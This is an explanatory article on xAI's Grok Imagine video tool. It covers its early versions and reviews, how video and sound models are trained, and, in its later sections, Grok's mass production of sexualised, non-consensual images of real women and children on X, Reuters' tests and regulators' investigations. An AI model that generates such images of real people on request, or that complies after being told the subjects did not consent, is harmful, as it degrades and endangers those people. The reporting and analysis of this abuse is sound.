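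The clips did not contain usable speech, so a user could not make a person in a clip say a particular line. ETCentric wrote on 8 August that Imagine generated ambient sound effects and background music but no dialogue, whereas Veo 3 could produce conversation with matching lip movements. Werth heard "rough sound effects and gibberish". The two accounts are compatible if some clips contained voice-like noises without real words.

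### Reviews and Musk's own standard

In an early test, Werth gave the prompt "Security camera footage of rabbits jumping on a trampoline at night" to Grok Imagine, Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora, copying a type of video that was popular online that summer. Grok returned still images that he found disappointing. He animated the least bad one and called the result "fine" but mediocre. Veo 3 and Sora did much better. Midjourney needed two attempts, but its picture and video were also better than Grok's and had the grainy look of real security footage.

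Midjourney also made a still image first and then animated it, so the two-step method can't fully explain Grok's weak result. Poor pictures probably explain part of it, since Werth was unhappy with the stills before they were animated. His test does not separate image quality from motion quality. A fairer test of the motion would have given Grok and Midjourney the same starting picture.

The comparison also used only one prompt, and Werth knew which tool had made each video. Overall, he found that Imagine seemed best suited to memes and anime. Drawn characters are easier to animate convincingly because viewers accept simplified faces and movements that would look wrong in a video of a real person.

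There is less evidence about human faces. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, said before the launch that Imagine could make realistic videos of people, and eWeek reported that users were making videos of celebrities. The likenesses were evidently good enough to cause concern, but neither these reports nor a test with rabbits shows much about whether faces kept their shape when heads turned or whether expressions changed naturally.

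Werth thought Imagine stood out only for its speed, making both images and videos "significantly faster" than its competitors. He published no times, so the size of the lead is unknown. The speed is not evidence of a more efficient model, because the short clips and probably small frames may explain it. A test of efficiency would have to time several models on clips of the same length and resolution, with the same computing power.

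Before the launch, a user on X compared Grok's videos with those of Google's Gemini. According to the NBC News copy, Musk replied that Imagine was an early beta and that people should judge it by the "fastest time to make a fun, shareable video", not by perfect picture or sound.

This is a reasonable goal for a social network, where someone posting a joke may prefer a passable clip now to a beautiful one in several minutes. A fast tool also lets them try again. But a fair test would measure the time until the user had a clip worth sharing, including failed attempts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Werth's review suggests that Imagine did well on the "fastest" part of Musk's standard, though his verdict on the rabbits leaves some doubt about the "fun, shareable" part.

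In the same reply, Musk promised a "heavy duty video model" that would train on 110,000 GB200s due to come online in August. The GB200 was one of Nvidia's newest data-centre products at the time, and xAI was adding GB200s to its Colossus supercomputer. The planned total was far more than the several thousand H100s that Hotshot had used. However, Musk did not say how many of the 110,000 xAI would use for video, or for how long, and xAI also needed Colossus for its language models.

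Musk's promise was about a future model, but some later descriptions link the 110,000 GPUs to the existing one. Basenor, for example, lists the engine behind Grok Imagine as "xAI Aurora (110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs)". Musk's statement does not support that. Users made their August clips with a model that xAI had trained before those GPUs were due to start running.

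## Version 0.9: picture and sound together, October 2025

### Three months with a small team

Ethan He joined xAI in mid-2025, when the company was about to start building video models. "There were no infra, no data, and no model," he told Latent Space. A few engineers then built and released version 0.9 in about three months. The October release date implies that they started around early July, a month before users made their first clips.

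"No infra" must have meant no infrastructure for video, because in the same interview Ethan He credited xAI's strong existing systems for handling data and running models with speeding up the work a lot. He had also spent about a year building Nvidia's video model, Cosmos, with colleagues there, so he roughly knew what to do the second time. He recalled few meetings at xAI, perhaps one short one a day, which left the rest of the time for building.

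Latent Space introduced Ethan He as "the guy who led it". Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, corrected this, saying that Haotian Liu drove the project for most of the time. Ethan He's account in the interview fits the correction fairly well, since he spoke of "a few engineers" and claimed to have led only a later, smaller group that worked on real-time video. The wider team grew considerably afterwards. xAI later cut most of it, and around 60 people who had worked on Imagine lost their jobs within a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

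Ethan He did not think at first that three months was possible. The team set its schedule by calculating the minimum number of days from how fast it could acquire videos, how long one round of training took, how much extra chips would shorten that round, and how long human labellers needed to return their work. A schedule like this has no slack in its slowest step, which helps explain why Ethan He cared so much about the speed of each experiment.

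### Many short experiments

Ethan He thinks the number of iterations a team can get through matters most in training a model. In each iteration, the team acquires new data or changes the algorithm, trains a model (often a small one) and checks whether it beats the previous one. In three months, a team can complete about 13 iterations if each takes a week or about 90 if each takes a day, and with more iterations it can tolerate more mistakes.

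He said most of the improvement came from finding small bugs in the data and training pipelines, and less from new algorithms. He gave no examples, but a typical bug would be a script that shifts a list of captions by one line, so that every clip gets its neighbour's description. Training would still run without an error message, and the only symptom would be a model that followed prompts badly. Researchers can find such a bug by looking closely at the data or by noticing that an experiment has done worse than it should.

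The engineers wrote most of this code without much help from AI. Ethan He recalled that coding models weren't "quite there yet" in mid-2025. A new algorithm or set of synthetic data could take a few weeks to program, and the team might have had no experiment to run in the meantime. When interviewed in June 2026, he thought the same job took a few hours, which could make computing power the bottleneck again.

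### From captions to pictures to video

Ethan He would not describe xAI's training recipe and drew on Nvidia's Cosmos instead, so the steps below are based on Nvidia's methods and common practice. xAI probably did something similar, but nobody has confirmed the details.

The first step is to write descriptions of the video clips. A video model learns from clips paired with text, and the internet has plenty of clips but few useful descriptions of them. Ethan He's example was a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today". A model trained on such pairs would learn almost nothing about what the word "mountain" refers to. Developers therefore use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, to caption every clip.

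People write the first descriptions by hand, and that model learns captioning from them. The Cosmos team asked its labellers to describe all the objects and characters, what they did to each other, and what they said, in enough detail that a blind person who heard the text could picture the video. Hotshot had captioned its clips in the same two stages.

A small share of the training clips usually has no caption, so the model also learns to produce video without a prompt. Ethan He said this helps the model generalise. It is also useful for guidance, which requires a model that works both with and without a prompt.

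A video model trained on detailed captions needs a full description and tends to leave out whatever the prompt doesn't include. If the prompt is only "a cat", the model may produce a motionless cat on a white background, because the prompt includes neither movement nor a place. Services therefore rewrite short prompts.

Next, builders train the compressor, and then an image model. The image model comes before the video model because pictures are a much cheaper way to teach language. A diffusion model of this kind learns what words mean only from its captions, so it needs very many captions. A team can afford to train on a billion captioned pictures, but a billion captioned videos would cost far more because each video contains many more tokens. If the team could afford only ten million videos, its model would see too little text and, by Ethan He's account, would be one that "does not understand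 human intention enough". The video model therefore starts from the trained image model, which already connects words with objects, places and styles, so training on video mainly has to teach it how things move.

If a video model renders an accordion incorrectly, training it on more video may not be the most efficient fix, since the problem may have started in the picture stage.

### Storing a billion videos

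Storing video is also expensive. Ethan He, again speaking of video models in general, gave a rough estimate of 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes, for a billion videos of 5 megabytes each. Teams usually also store the compressor's output for every video, which takes up about the same amount of space, and he put the total at tens of petabytes.

During the interview, one of the hosts looked up Amazon's prices. Storing 5 petabytes cost about $100,000 a month, and downloading them once cost about $230,000. Ethan He put the combined cost of storage and network at a few million dollars a month. These figures are consistent if a team downloads all the data several times a month. With 10 petabytes, storage comes to about $200,000 a month and each full download to $460,000, so five training runs in a month, each with one full download, would bring the bill to $2.5 million.

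xAI had its own data centre and could have avoided most of those fees. But companies that build data centres for GPUs don't always plan for this much storage, as Ethan He pointed out, and expensive chips stand idle if the videos reach them too slowly. The Cosmos team did a lot of work to prevent that.

Ethan He thought that training a large video model costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model. Cosmos trained on tens of trillions of visual tokens. A video dataset can easily reach that size, because five seconds of video came to 50,000 or 60,000 tokens in Cosmos, and a billion such clips would make 50 to 60 trillion.

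### Why sound is harder than pictures

Version 0.9 generated picture and sound jointly, according to Ethan He. In joint generation, each can adjust to the other as the clip is made. The alternative is to finish the silent video first and have a second model add a soundtrack. That can work for rain or footsteps, but it works poorly for speech because the second model has to find words that fit the existing lip movements.

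One difficulty is that speech and music are different kinds of material. Ethan He described speech as close to text, a sequence of separate units with some characteristics of the voice added. Language models handle such sequences well, and many can hold a fluent spoken conversation, but he noted that these models usually sing badly. In music, pitch, loudness and tone colour vary continuously, so a fixed set of codes captures them less well.

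One of the hosts objected that speech researchers would disagree. The objection has some merit, because a transcript leaves out hesitations, stumbles and the tone that can make the same sentence friendly or furious. Ethan He answered that speech was "largely" like text. That is a fair claim about the words but less accurate about how they are delivered, which matters a great deal in a clip of two people quarrelling.

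Captions were a second problem. Most vision-language models could process pictures, fewer could process video, and most could not process sound, so the method for captioning pictures did not carry over to audio. Models that could process music might name a song but were poor at describing its beat, tone and details. Ethan He set a standard similar to the one for video, that a deaf person should be able to reconstruct the music from the text. Meeting it took a lot of synthetic data and human work.

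Sound also has to match a video's timing more closely than a caption does. "A man drops a glass and swears" is a good description of a clip whether the glass lands after one second or four, but the sound of the glass has to come at the moment it lands. A model doesn't learn this from ordinary captions, which rarely include the time of each event, so it needs some built-in way to track time.

Ethan He did not explain how xAI provided it. One common method is to give every video token and every audio token a position on the same clock and let the two kinds attend to each other. Suppose the compressor packs four frames into one, as in *Wan*, so that each latent frame covers about 167 milliseconds, and the audio has 25 tokens a second. About four audio tokens then fall within each latent frame, and the model learns in training to match them to that moment of the picture. The training clips must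 also be closely synchronized, because if the sound in many of them runs 100 milliseconds late, the model will learn to make late sound.

Ethan He said he believed version 0.9 was the first model of this kind deployed at a large scale. That claim is doubtful. Google's Veo 3 could already produce conversation with matching lip movements in August, when ETCentric compared it with the first version of Imagine, and OpenAI's Sora 2, which also makes sound, came out a few days before version 0.9. xAI could fairly claim to offer unusually open access, since Sora 2 was available by invitation only.

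### The release of 5 to 7 October

The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk* dates Musk's announcement to 5 October 2025, five days after the launch of Sora 2. Influencer Marketing Hub (2025) reproduces his post, "Grok Imagine upgraded to V0.9", with the date 6 October. The difference may come from time zones. xAI followed with two posts on 7 October.

Startup Recipe (2025), a Korean news site for start-ups, carries both in full. The first promised "massive upgrades from v0.1 in visual quality, motion, audio generation, and more" and said the model was free on all of xAI's products. The second showed a dragon with matching sound and promised "cinematic experiences straight out of the box—no editing required". xAI gave no measurements to support these claims. Ethan He later took a more modest view of editing, saying that professional creators work on generated clips in an editor.

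According to Startup Recipe, version 0.9 could make people speak in time with their lip movements and make them sing. It could also show fast movement without the picture breaking up, and shift the focus from one part of a scene to another. These were largely the weak points of version 0.1, whose clips had sound effects and music but only gibberish for voices.

Grok Imagine had added speech a month earlier. On 5 September an X user who posts as DogeDesigner wrote that "Grok Imagine videos can now talk" and told people to try the speech mode. Version 0.9 therefore did not introduce talking clips, and the improvement xAI claimed in October must have been in quality, and perhaps also in method. The September mode could have added a voice to a finished clip, with joint generation following in October, but xAI has not explained how it worked.

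According to Influencer Marketing Hub, free users got a daily allowance and subscribers got more options. If so, access was more limited than "free on all our products" suggests, though both statements can be true.

The same article gives generation times of five seconds for a standard video and under 15 seconds for a high-resolution one, but it names no source and reports no test. The second figure is particularly hard to accept, since xAI presented 720p as a new feature four months later. Rocky (2025), in *Grok drops a big one! Imagine v0.9 video generation model arrives*, repeats both numbers in nearly the same words, so the two articles probably share an origin and should count as one source. Such times are possible for a short, low-resolution clip, because distillation can cut the number of denoising steps to a handful, but nobody appears to have timed version 0.9 and published the result.

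### What testers found

Rocky's article is more useful where it describes a test, using a prompt for a stylish Japanese woman having fashion photographs taken in front of Tokyo Tower. Imagine very quickly generated a page of still images and added more as Rocky scrolled. A button then turned the chosen image into a video. The movement looked natural and the clip had a voice-over, though Rocky had not asked for speech or any particular motion. Imagine also turned an uploaded photograph into a video without a prompt.

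This is one favourable result from a reviewer who was already enthusiastic, but it shows that on 9 October the web version still worked in two steps, making a picture and then a video, as it had in August.

Users on X also praised the model. One, whose post Influencer Marketing Hub reproduces, admired a figure whose hips moved correctly and whose weight visibly shifted from leg to leg. These details are worth checking because weight is one of the first things to go wrong in generated movement. But people tend to post their best clips, so such posts show what the model could do on a good attempt, not how often it did it.

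Tom's Guide published the fullest comparison from that week, *How does Grok Imagine compare to Sora 2?* Its reviewer, Amanda Caswell, gave both tools the same seven prompts, and Sora 2 won five rounds.

| Scene | Winner | Grok's clip, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in a sweater drinking coffee | Grok | Charming, with an almost human posture |
| Man waiting in a rainy street | Sora 2 | The man walked, stiffly, instead of waiting |
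| Hummingbird over a flower | Sora 2 | Oversized dewdrops that fell like marbles |
| Corgi reading by a fire | Sora 2 | Stiff movement and odd proportions |
| Train in a snowy city | Sora 2, narrowly | Realistic, with a sweeping camera movement |
| Artist's hands mixing paint | Sora 2 | Dust in the air looked like smoke |
| White fox in an enchanted forest | Grok | Like a storybook, though not fully realistic |

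Grok lost on realism, movement and details of the prompt, and both of its wins were with fanciful animals. This is consistent with Mashable's August review, which found version 0.1 best suited to memes and anime. The train clip is the best sign of progress, as the reviewer called it one of Grok's most realistic yet.

The score is weak evidence that either tool is better, because a result at least as lopsided as 5–2 would turn up 45% of the time if each round were a coin toss. The reviewer also knew which tool had made each clip, and judged some rounds by mood and others by accuracy. In the first round, Sora 2's cat lapped at the coffee realistically, but the reviewer chose Grok's because it was funnier.

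This may not have been a test of version 0.9. The article does not name the version of Grok, and it came out less than a week after Sora 2, at almost the same time as Musk's announcement. Its remark that Imagine was "now free to all users" fits the October release, but the clips could have come from the old model or from both models.

The test also did not cover the main new feature, since none of the seven prompts called for speech. The reviewer praised Sora 2's sound in three rounds, for gentle music, a crackling fire and a pulsing soundtrack, but did not mention Grok's sound in any of them, perhaps because it was unremarkable.

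The better evidence on dialogue comes from 2026 and a later state of the tool. In *AI video supertest*, the tester dantaylorwatt gave 15 video models a picture of three versions of himself and the prompt "These 3 British men discuss the weather". Six models could not make sound, and Grok Imagine was one of three among the other nine that struggled to match the words to the right speaker. When several people are in the frame, a model evidently has to keep track of who is talking as well as match the voice to the moment. That is especially hard with three men who have the same face, so Grok Imagine might have done better with an ordinary conversation.

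### Longer clips, November 2025 to January 2026

Version 0.9 did not bring longer clips. On 13 November Musk promised 15-second videos and "much improved sound" by the following week. On 20 November an early tester posted a 15-second clip in what he called HD and said users would soon be able to choose between 6, 10, 12 and 15 seconds. IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025) treated this as the feature's release, but it was a preview, since the tester had said the options were coming "soon".

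The clip showed a soldier in armour firing a rifle on a smoky battlefield, and IBTimes UK compared it to promotional footage for a game. The tester published the prompt, which asked for a shaky hand-held camera, a rapid zoom, flying dust and distant explosions. The scene flattered the model because smoke and camera shake hide small errors, a helmet can hide a face, and no dialogue is needed. A calm 15-second shot of two people talking would have been a better test of whether the model could keep a scene consistent.

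Most users had to wait until January 2026 for longer videos, which ran to 10 seconds. Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported on 22 January that Musk had posted, "Grok Imagine now does 10 second videos with better video and much better audio." Users could not yet set the length of a clip. The rollout was also incomplete, which may be why Liputan6's *Grok Imagine Upgraded 10-Second Videos with Advanced Audio* (2026) dates the update to 27 January. Dunya News reported that the update was free on the app and the web.

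Dunya News and the Gizbot article *Elon Musk's xAI Enables 10-sec Video Generation on Grok Imagine* both said the earlier limit was five seconds, and Gizbot wrote that the update doubled it. Evidence from the launch suggests the limit was six seconds, which was also the shortest length on the tester's list in November.

xAI did not say why 15 seconds had shrunk to 10. Liputan6 mentions speculation among early users about a lack of computing capacity, and the arithmetic makes that plausible. Going from six seconds to 15 multiplies the attention pairs by more than six, compared with 2.8 for a 10-second clip. For a free service with millions of users, that is a large difference.

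It is less clear when Imagine began making clips from text alone. FocalML's *Grok Imagine Launches AI Text to Video in October* dates a major text-to-video update to that month, with steadier frames, more natural light and better human movement. But it is a vendor's blog post and weak evidence, and Rocky's test shows the picture-first method still in use on 9 October. By late January, Liputan6 listed both text-to-video and image-to-video, so the change came at some point in those four months. Users might hardly have noticed it, since a tool can generate a starting picture without showing it to them.

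It is also unclear which model made the 10-second clips. xAI advertised the same improvements, longer videos with better sound, when it released version 1.0 a few days later, so the January users may already have been trying an early form of that version.

### What Aurora has to do with the video models

In July 2025 the Grok account on X described Imagine as "powered by Aurora", in the statement that Gülen quoted. Many later articles repeat this, and it is the main reason people treat Aurora and Grok Imagine as one line of models. The account is an unreliable source because it mostly posts answers that the chatbot writes automatically, so a language model may have produced the sentence. LatestLY's *Grok Imagine* (2025) reported that a few days later the same account, replying to a post by Musk, described the new feature as "powered by xAI's latest models", without mentioning Aurora.

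Even if the July statement came from someone who knew, it could mean several things. Every clip in August began as a still image, so Aurora may have drawn the image and a different model animated it. Imagine would then have been "powered by Aurora" even though its video model was not. xAI could also have built the video model from Aurora, or "Aurora" could have become a brand name for whatever ran inside Imagine.

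Ethan He's account suggests that version 0.9, at least, was not developed directly from Aurora. He said there was no model when the project began, and he called version 0.9 Grok Imagine's first model. The general process he described uses diffusion, whereas xAI had announced Aurora as an autoregressive model. When one of the hosts said that Grok had earlier relied on Black Forest Labs for pictures, without mentioning Aurora, Ethan He did not mention it either.

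This evidence is not conclusive. Ethan He was recalling events from a year before, and he may have favored the better story, that the model was built from nothing rather than from a colleague's model. The standard process he described was that of Cosmos. The host concluded from it that Grok's image model was not an autoregressive language model with a diffusion stage at the end, a design the host attributed to some of Grok's rivals. Ethan He said he could not comment, so the model could still have a mixed design in which an autoregressive network plans the picture and a diffusion stage draws it. Even so, version 0.9 was most likely a new model, with Aurora either making Imagine's still images in the early months or contributing only its name.

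This reading doesn't explain where version 0.1 came from. Users were making clips with it by 2 August, roughly a month after Ethan He's team began with no data, which left very little time to collect and caption videos, train an image model and then train a video model. Other people at xAI, possibly including the former Hotshot staff, may have built version 0.1, or Ethan He may not have counted an early prototype as a model. xAI presented version 0.9 as an upgrade from version 0.1, but the version numbers refer to the product, so the two versions may have used separately developed networks.

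ETCentric gave a different account in August 2025, reporting that Imagine had replaced Aurora, which xAI had retired in May after a series of offensive posts. If so, Aurora is unlikely to have been powering Imagine in July. But ETCentric gave no source for the retirement, and the July statement, though weak evidence, suggests that Aurora was still in use.

Build Fast with AI (2026) wrote that version 1.5 ran on a successor to Aurora, an "Aurora-2 engine" that xAI had introduced earlier that year. Basenor's *Grok Imagine Explained in 4 Points* (2026) credited Aurora-2 with freeing xAI from other companies' models. Days later, Basenor's *xAI Launches Imagine* (2026) named the engine as xAI's "proprietary Aurora and Flux models", but Flux is the Black Forest Labs model that Aurora had replaced. Basenor is a shop whose two accounts are incompatible, so it is not a reliable source for either,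 and Build Fast with AI offered no evidence for the name "Aurora-2".

Summify, which publishes automatic summaries of podcasts, makes a similar error about the model's size. Its summary gives Grok Imagine 7 billion parameters, but in the interview Ethan He gave that number for the Cosmos video model.

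## Sexualised images and the limits placed on the tool

### The "spicy" setting

Aurora drew politicians and celebrities freely in December 2024, though reporters got no nudity from it. xAI relaxed that limit in August 2025. "Spicy", one of four animation settings in the first version of Imagine, could turn a still image into a video with nudity. According to EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, Spicy appeared once a user turned on adult content in Grok's settings.

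*Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter of 14 August from the Consumer Federation of America, gives the best account of the Spicy setting's early limits. In tests on 11 August, Imagine did not offer Spicy for real photographs that users had uploaded, but it did for pictures it had generated itself, some of which looked like real people.

Famous people got little protection. The letter quotes Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used the setting, without asking for nudity. One test can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that xAI had few safeguards in place, since Weatherbed had not tried to bypass them.

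The age check was also weak. The phone app asked for a year of birth but had already filled in 2000, which made the user an adult. The website showed two buttons and highlighted the one for people aged 18 or over.

Fifteen organisations signed the letter, which asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate. They argued that xAI was knowingly helping people break laws against AI-generated intimate images, which 38 states had passed by then. They also objected to training on people's photographs without consent, which they could only call likely because xAI had not disclosed its training data.

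The letter described the exclusion of real photographs as a "small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any time, and warned that reversing it would release a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes. Four months later, X made it easy to edit real photographs through a different feature.

### Edited photographs on X

In late December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the network with one click. Users could also reply to someone's post and ask Grok's public account to change the photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many people asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. The results were still images, so they had little to do with Imagine's video model.

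Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times).

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, identified public figures in only 6% of a collection of 20,000 Grok images. About 8,500 different users had requested the images, so the abuse was not limited to a small group. In some cases, teenagers posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, men in the replies asked for degrading or sexualised versions, and Grok produced them.

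The requests were often meant to humiliate. Indicator, a publication about online deception, described altered pictures of a Holocaust survivor and of a woman whom a US immigration agent had just killed. Conger and colleagues quoted a woman who wrote "I didn't give you my permission" to Grok under a sexualised picture of herself.

### How many images there were

Three groups estimated the scale of Grok's sexualised image output from samples of its posts on X. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which published its estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

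| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised people, including about 23,000 images of children |

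The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ largely because the two groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and chose a conservative figure. The Center also counted men and children, covered two more days, and treated any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

Sampling error has little effect on the larger figure. With 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images, but 23,000 is the middle of that range, not a minimum.

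Errors by the image classifier could matter more. The Center reported an F1 score of 95% for the AI tool that sorted the images. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. If both were 95%, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the estimate of 3 million would be correct. But a precision of 91% with a recall above 99% gives the same score, and the true total would then be about 2.75 million. People manually checked the tool's selection of images of children.

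None of these figures measures consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its total includes invented people, willing people and pictures that were already sexualised. Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was often missing, since 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post, but that figure covers all mentions of Grok, including ordinary questions.

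In Bouchaud's collection, Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualised. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the collection, compared with the Center's 0.5%. The rates are hard to compare because Bouchaud's collection ended on 1 January, before most of the wave, and the two groups used different definitions.

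All three estimates also leave out anything people made in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, said people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

### Two restrictions in January

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post in which the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and said "we" were urgently fixing them. The chatbot itself may have written the post. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users. In a statement carried by TechSpot, the spokesperson said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that X would remove such content and permanently suspend the accounts.

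X first limited image generation through Grok on X to paying users, on 8 January according to the New York Times or 9 January according to the Center. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make the same kinds of images. Futurism noted that Grok's website also continued to produce graphic sexual images for free.

The second restriction came on 14 January, when X announced that Grok would stop altering photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, Holyrood reported. This rule applied to paying users too. X added further limits in places "where such content is illegal" but did not list them. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

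Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikini pictures, though it still produced some revealing ones. The new rule did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. X had dealt mainly with publicly visible images, and the people shown in private ones might never learn that those images existed.

### Did the restrictions work?

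Musk said Grok had stopped making sexualised images of people without their consent. A reporter from The Verge tested this claim with photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a larger test by Reuters. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented.

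Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts by reporters (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts (67%).

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes at xAI or from chance. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. The first round began on the day X announced its new rule, so some attempts may have come before the rule fully took effect. That explanation does not apply to the second round, which came two weeks later.

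Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. Refusing was thus technically possible, and xAI had either not tried hard enough or chosen a looser standard. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so many of the pictures may have fallen outside laws such as the US Take It Down Act, even though the people shown would have hated them. xAI answered detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

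Some users had the opposite complaint, that xAI now blocked harmless requests. Both complaints can be true, because a typical filter gives each request or finished picture a risk score and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more ordinary holiday photographs. Grok also explained its refusals poorly. It failed to produce the requested image in 24 of Reuters' 98 attempts, but described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those. In the others, it often gave no response, returned a generic error or generated an image of someone else. A user whose harmless request was blocked would not learn why from such responses.

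Later reports found continuing failures. In June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, relayed a finding by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok was still generating banned content. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

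xAI had commercial reasons to be reluctant. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, covered a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. If that is right, a strict ban on sexual content would have cost xAI a large part of its audience, although a company can allow adult content and still refuse to undress real people. Staffing was thin too. Internal documents put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites.

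### Watermarks and takedowns

When Latent Space asked Ethan He about safety in June 2026, he said that many countries do not allow AI-generated videos without a watermark, and that Grok Imagine had watermarks in all of them. He also said that many video takedowns happened "extremely fast". He gave no times and did not describe the watermarks.

A watermark can be a visible logo or a hidden pattern. The best-known hidden one is SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI has adopted. It makes tiny changes throughout a picture, which people cannot see but a detector can find. Ethan He considered the public method a weakness because people can study it and work out how to remove the mark. He expected removal to remain possible even as watermarks improve.

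He also thought fakes would get harder to spot by eye. Some generators train against a second network trained to distinguish their output from real pictures, so they learn to remove the flaws that reveal a fake. Ethan He now checks whether the events in a clip make sense, while one of the hosts listens for sound that does not fit.

Watermarks would have done little against the abuse on X. Grok's own account posted the images publicly, so viewers already knew they were fake. The victims objected that the pictures existed and that strangers could see them.

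Takedowns matter more for those victims, and the evidence on removal is less favourable than Ethan He's account. The Center found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had posted them. Ethan He was speaking of videos and the Center of still images, so both could be right, but a platform should remove images of children first.

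### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, began its own investigation.

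The Online Safety Act covers content that people share with other users, but much of what a chatbot makes for one person falls outside it. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. X's January rule did not restrict that service either.

In the latest entry in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, but said this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the questions about child users without making a finding. Ofcom is still examining whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. It can fine X up to £18 million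 or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue a provisional notice and hear X's response. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

A European Commission spokesman responded on 5 January: "This is not spicy. This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). On 26 January, shortly before version 1.0 came out, the Commission opened a formal case. The case will assess whether X properly judged and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

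The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle, who has studied X's reports under the Digital Services Act, thinks the Commission has strong grounds. The act requires large platforms to assess their services' risks every year, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle rejects this, arguing in an opinion piece that Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it, but the Commission has not yet ruled on the point.

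An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old ones. However, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new British and American rules require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

In the United States, the main official pressure came from the states. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent non-consensual images of people in revealing clothing or suggestive poses. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. When Reuters asked about the case after its tests, the office said its investigation was "still very much underway". The FTC did not answer Reuters' questions.

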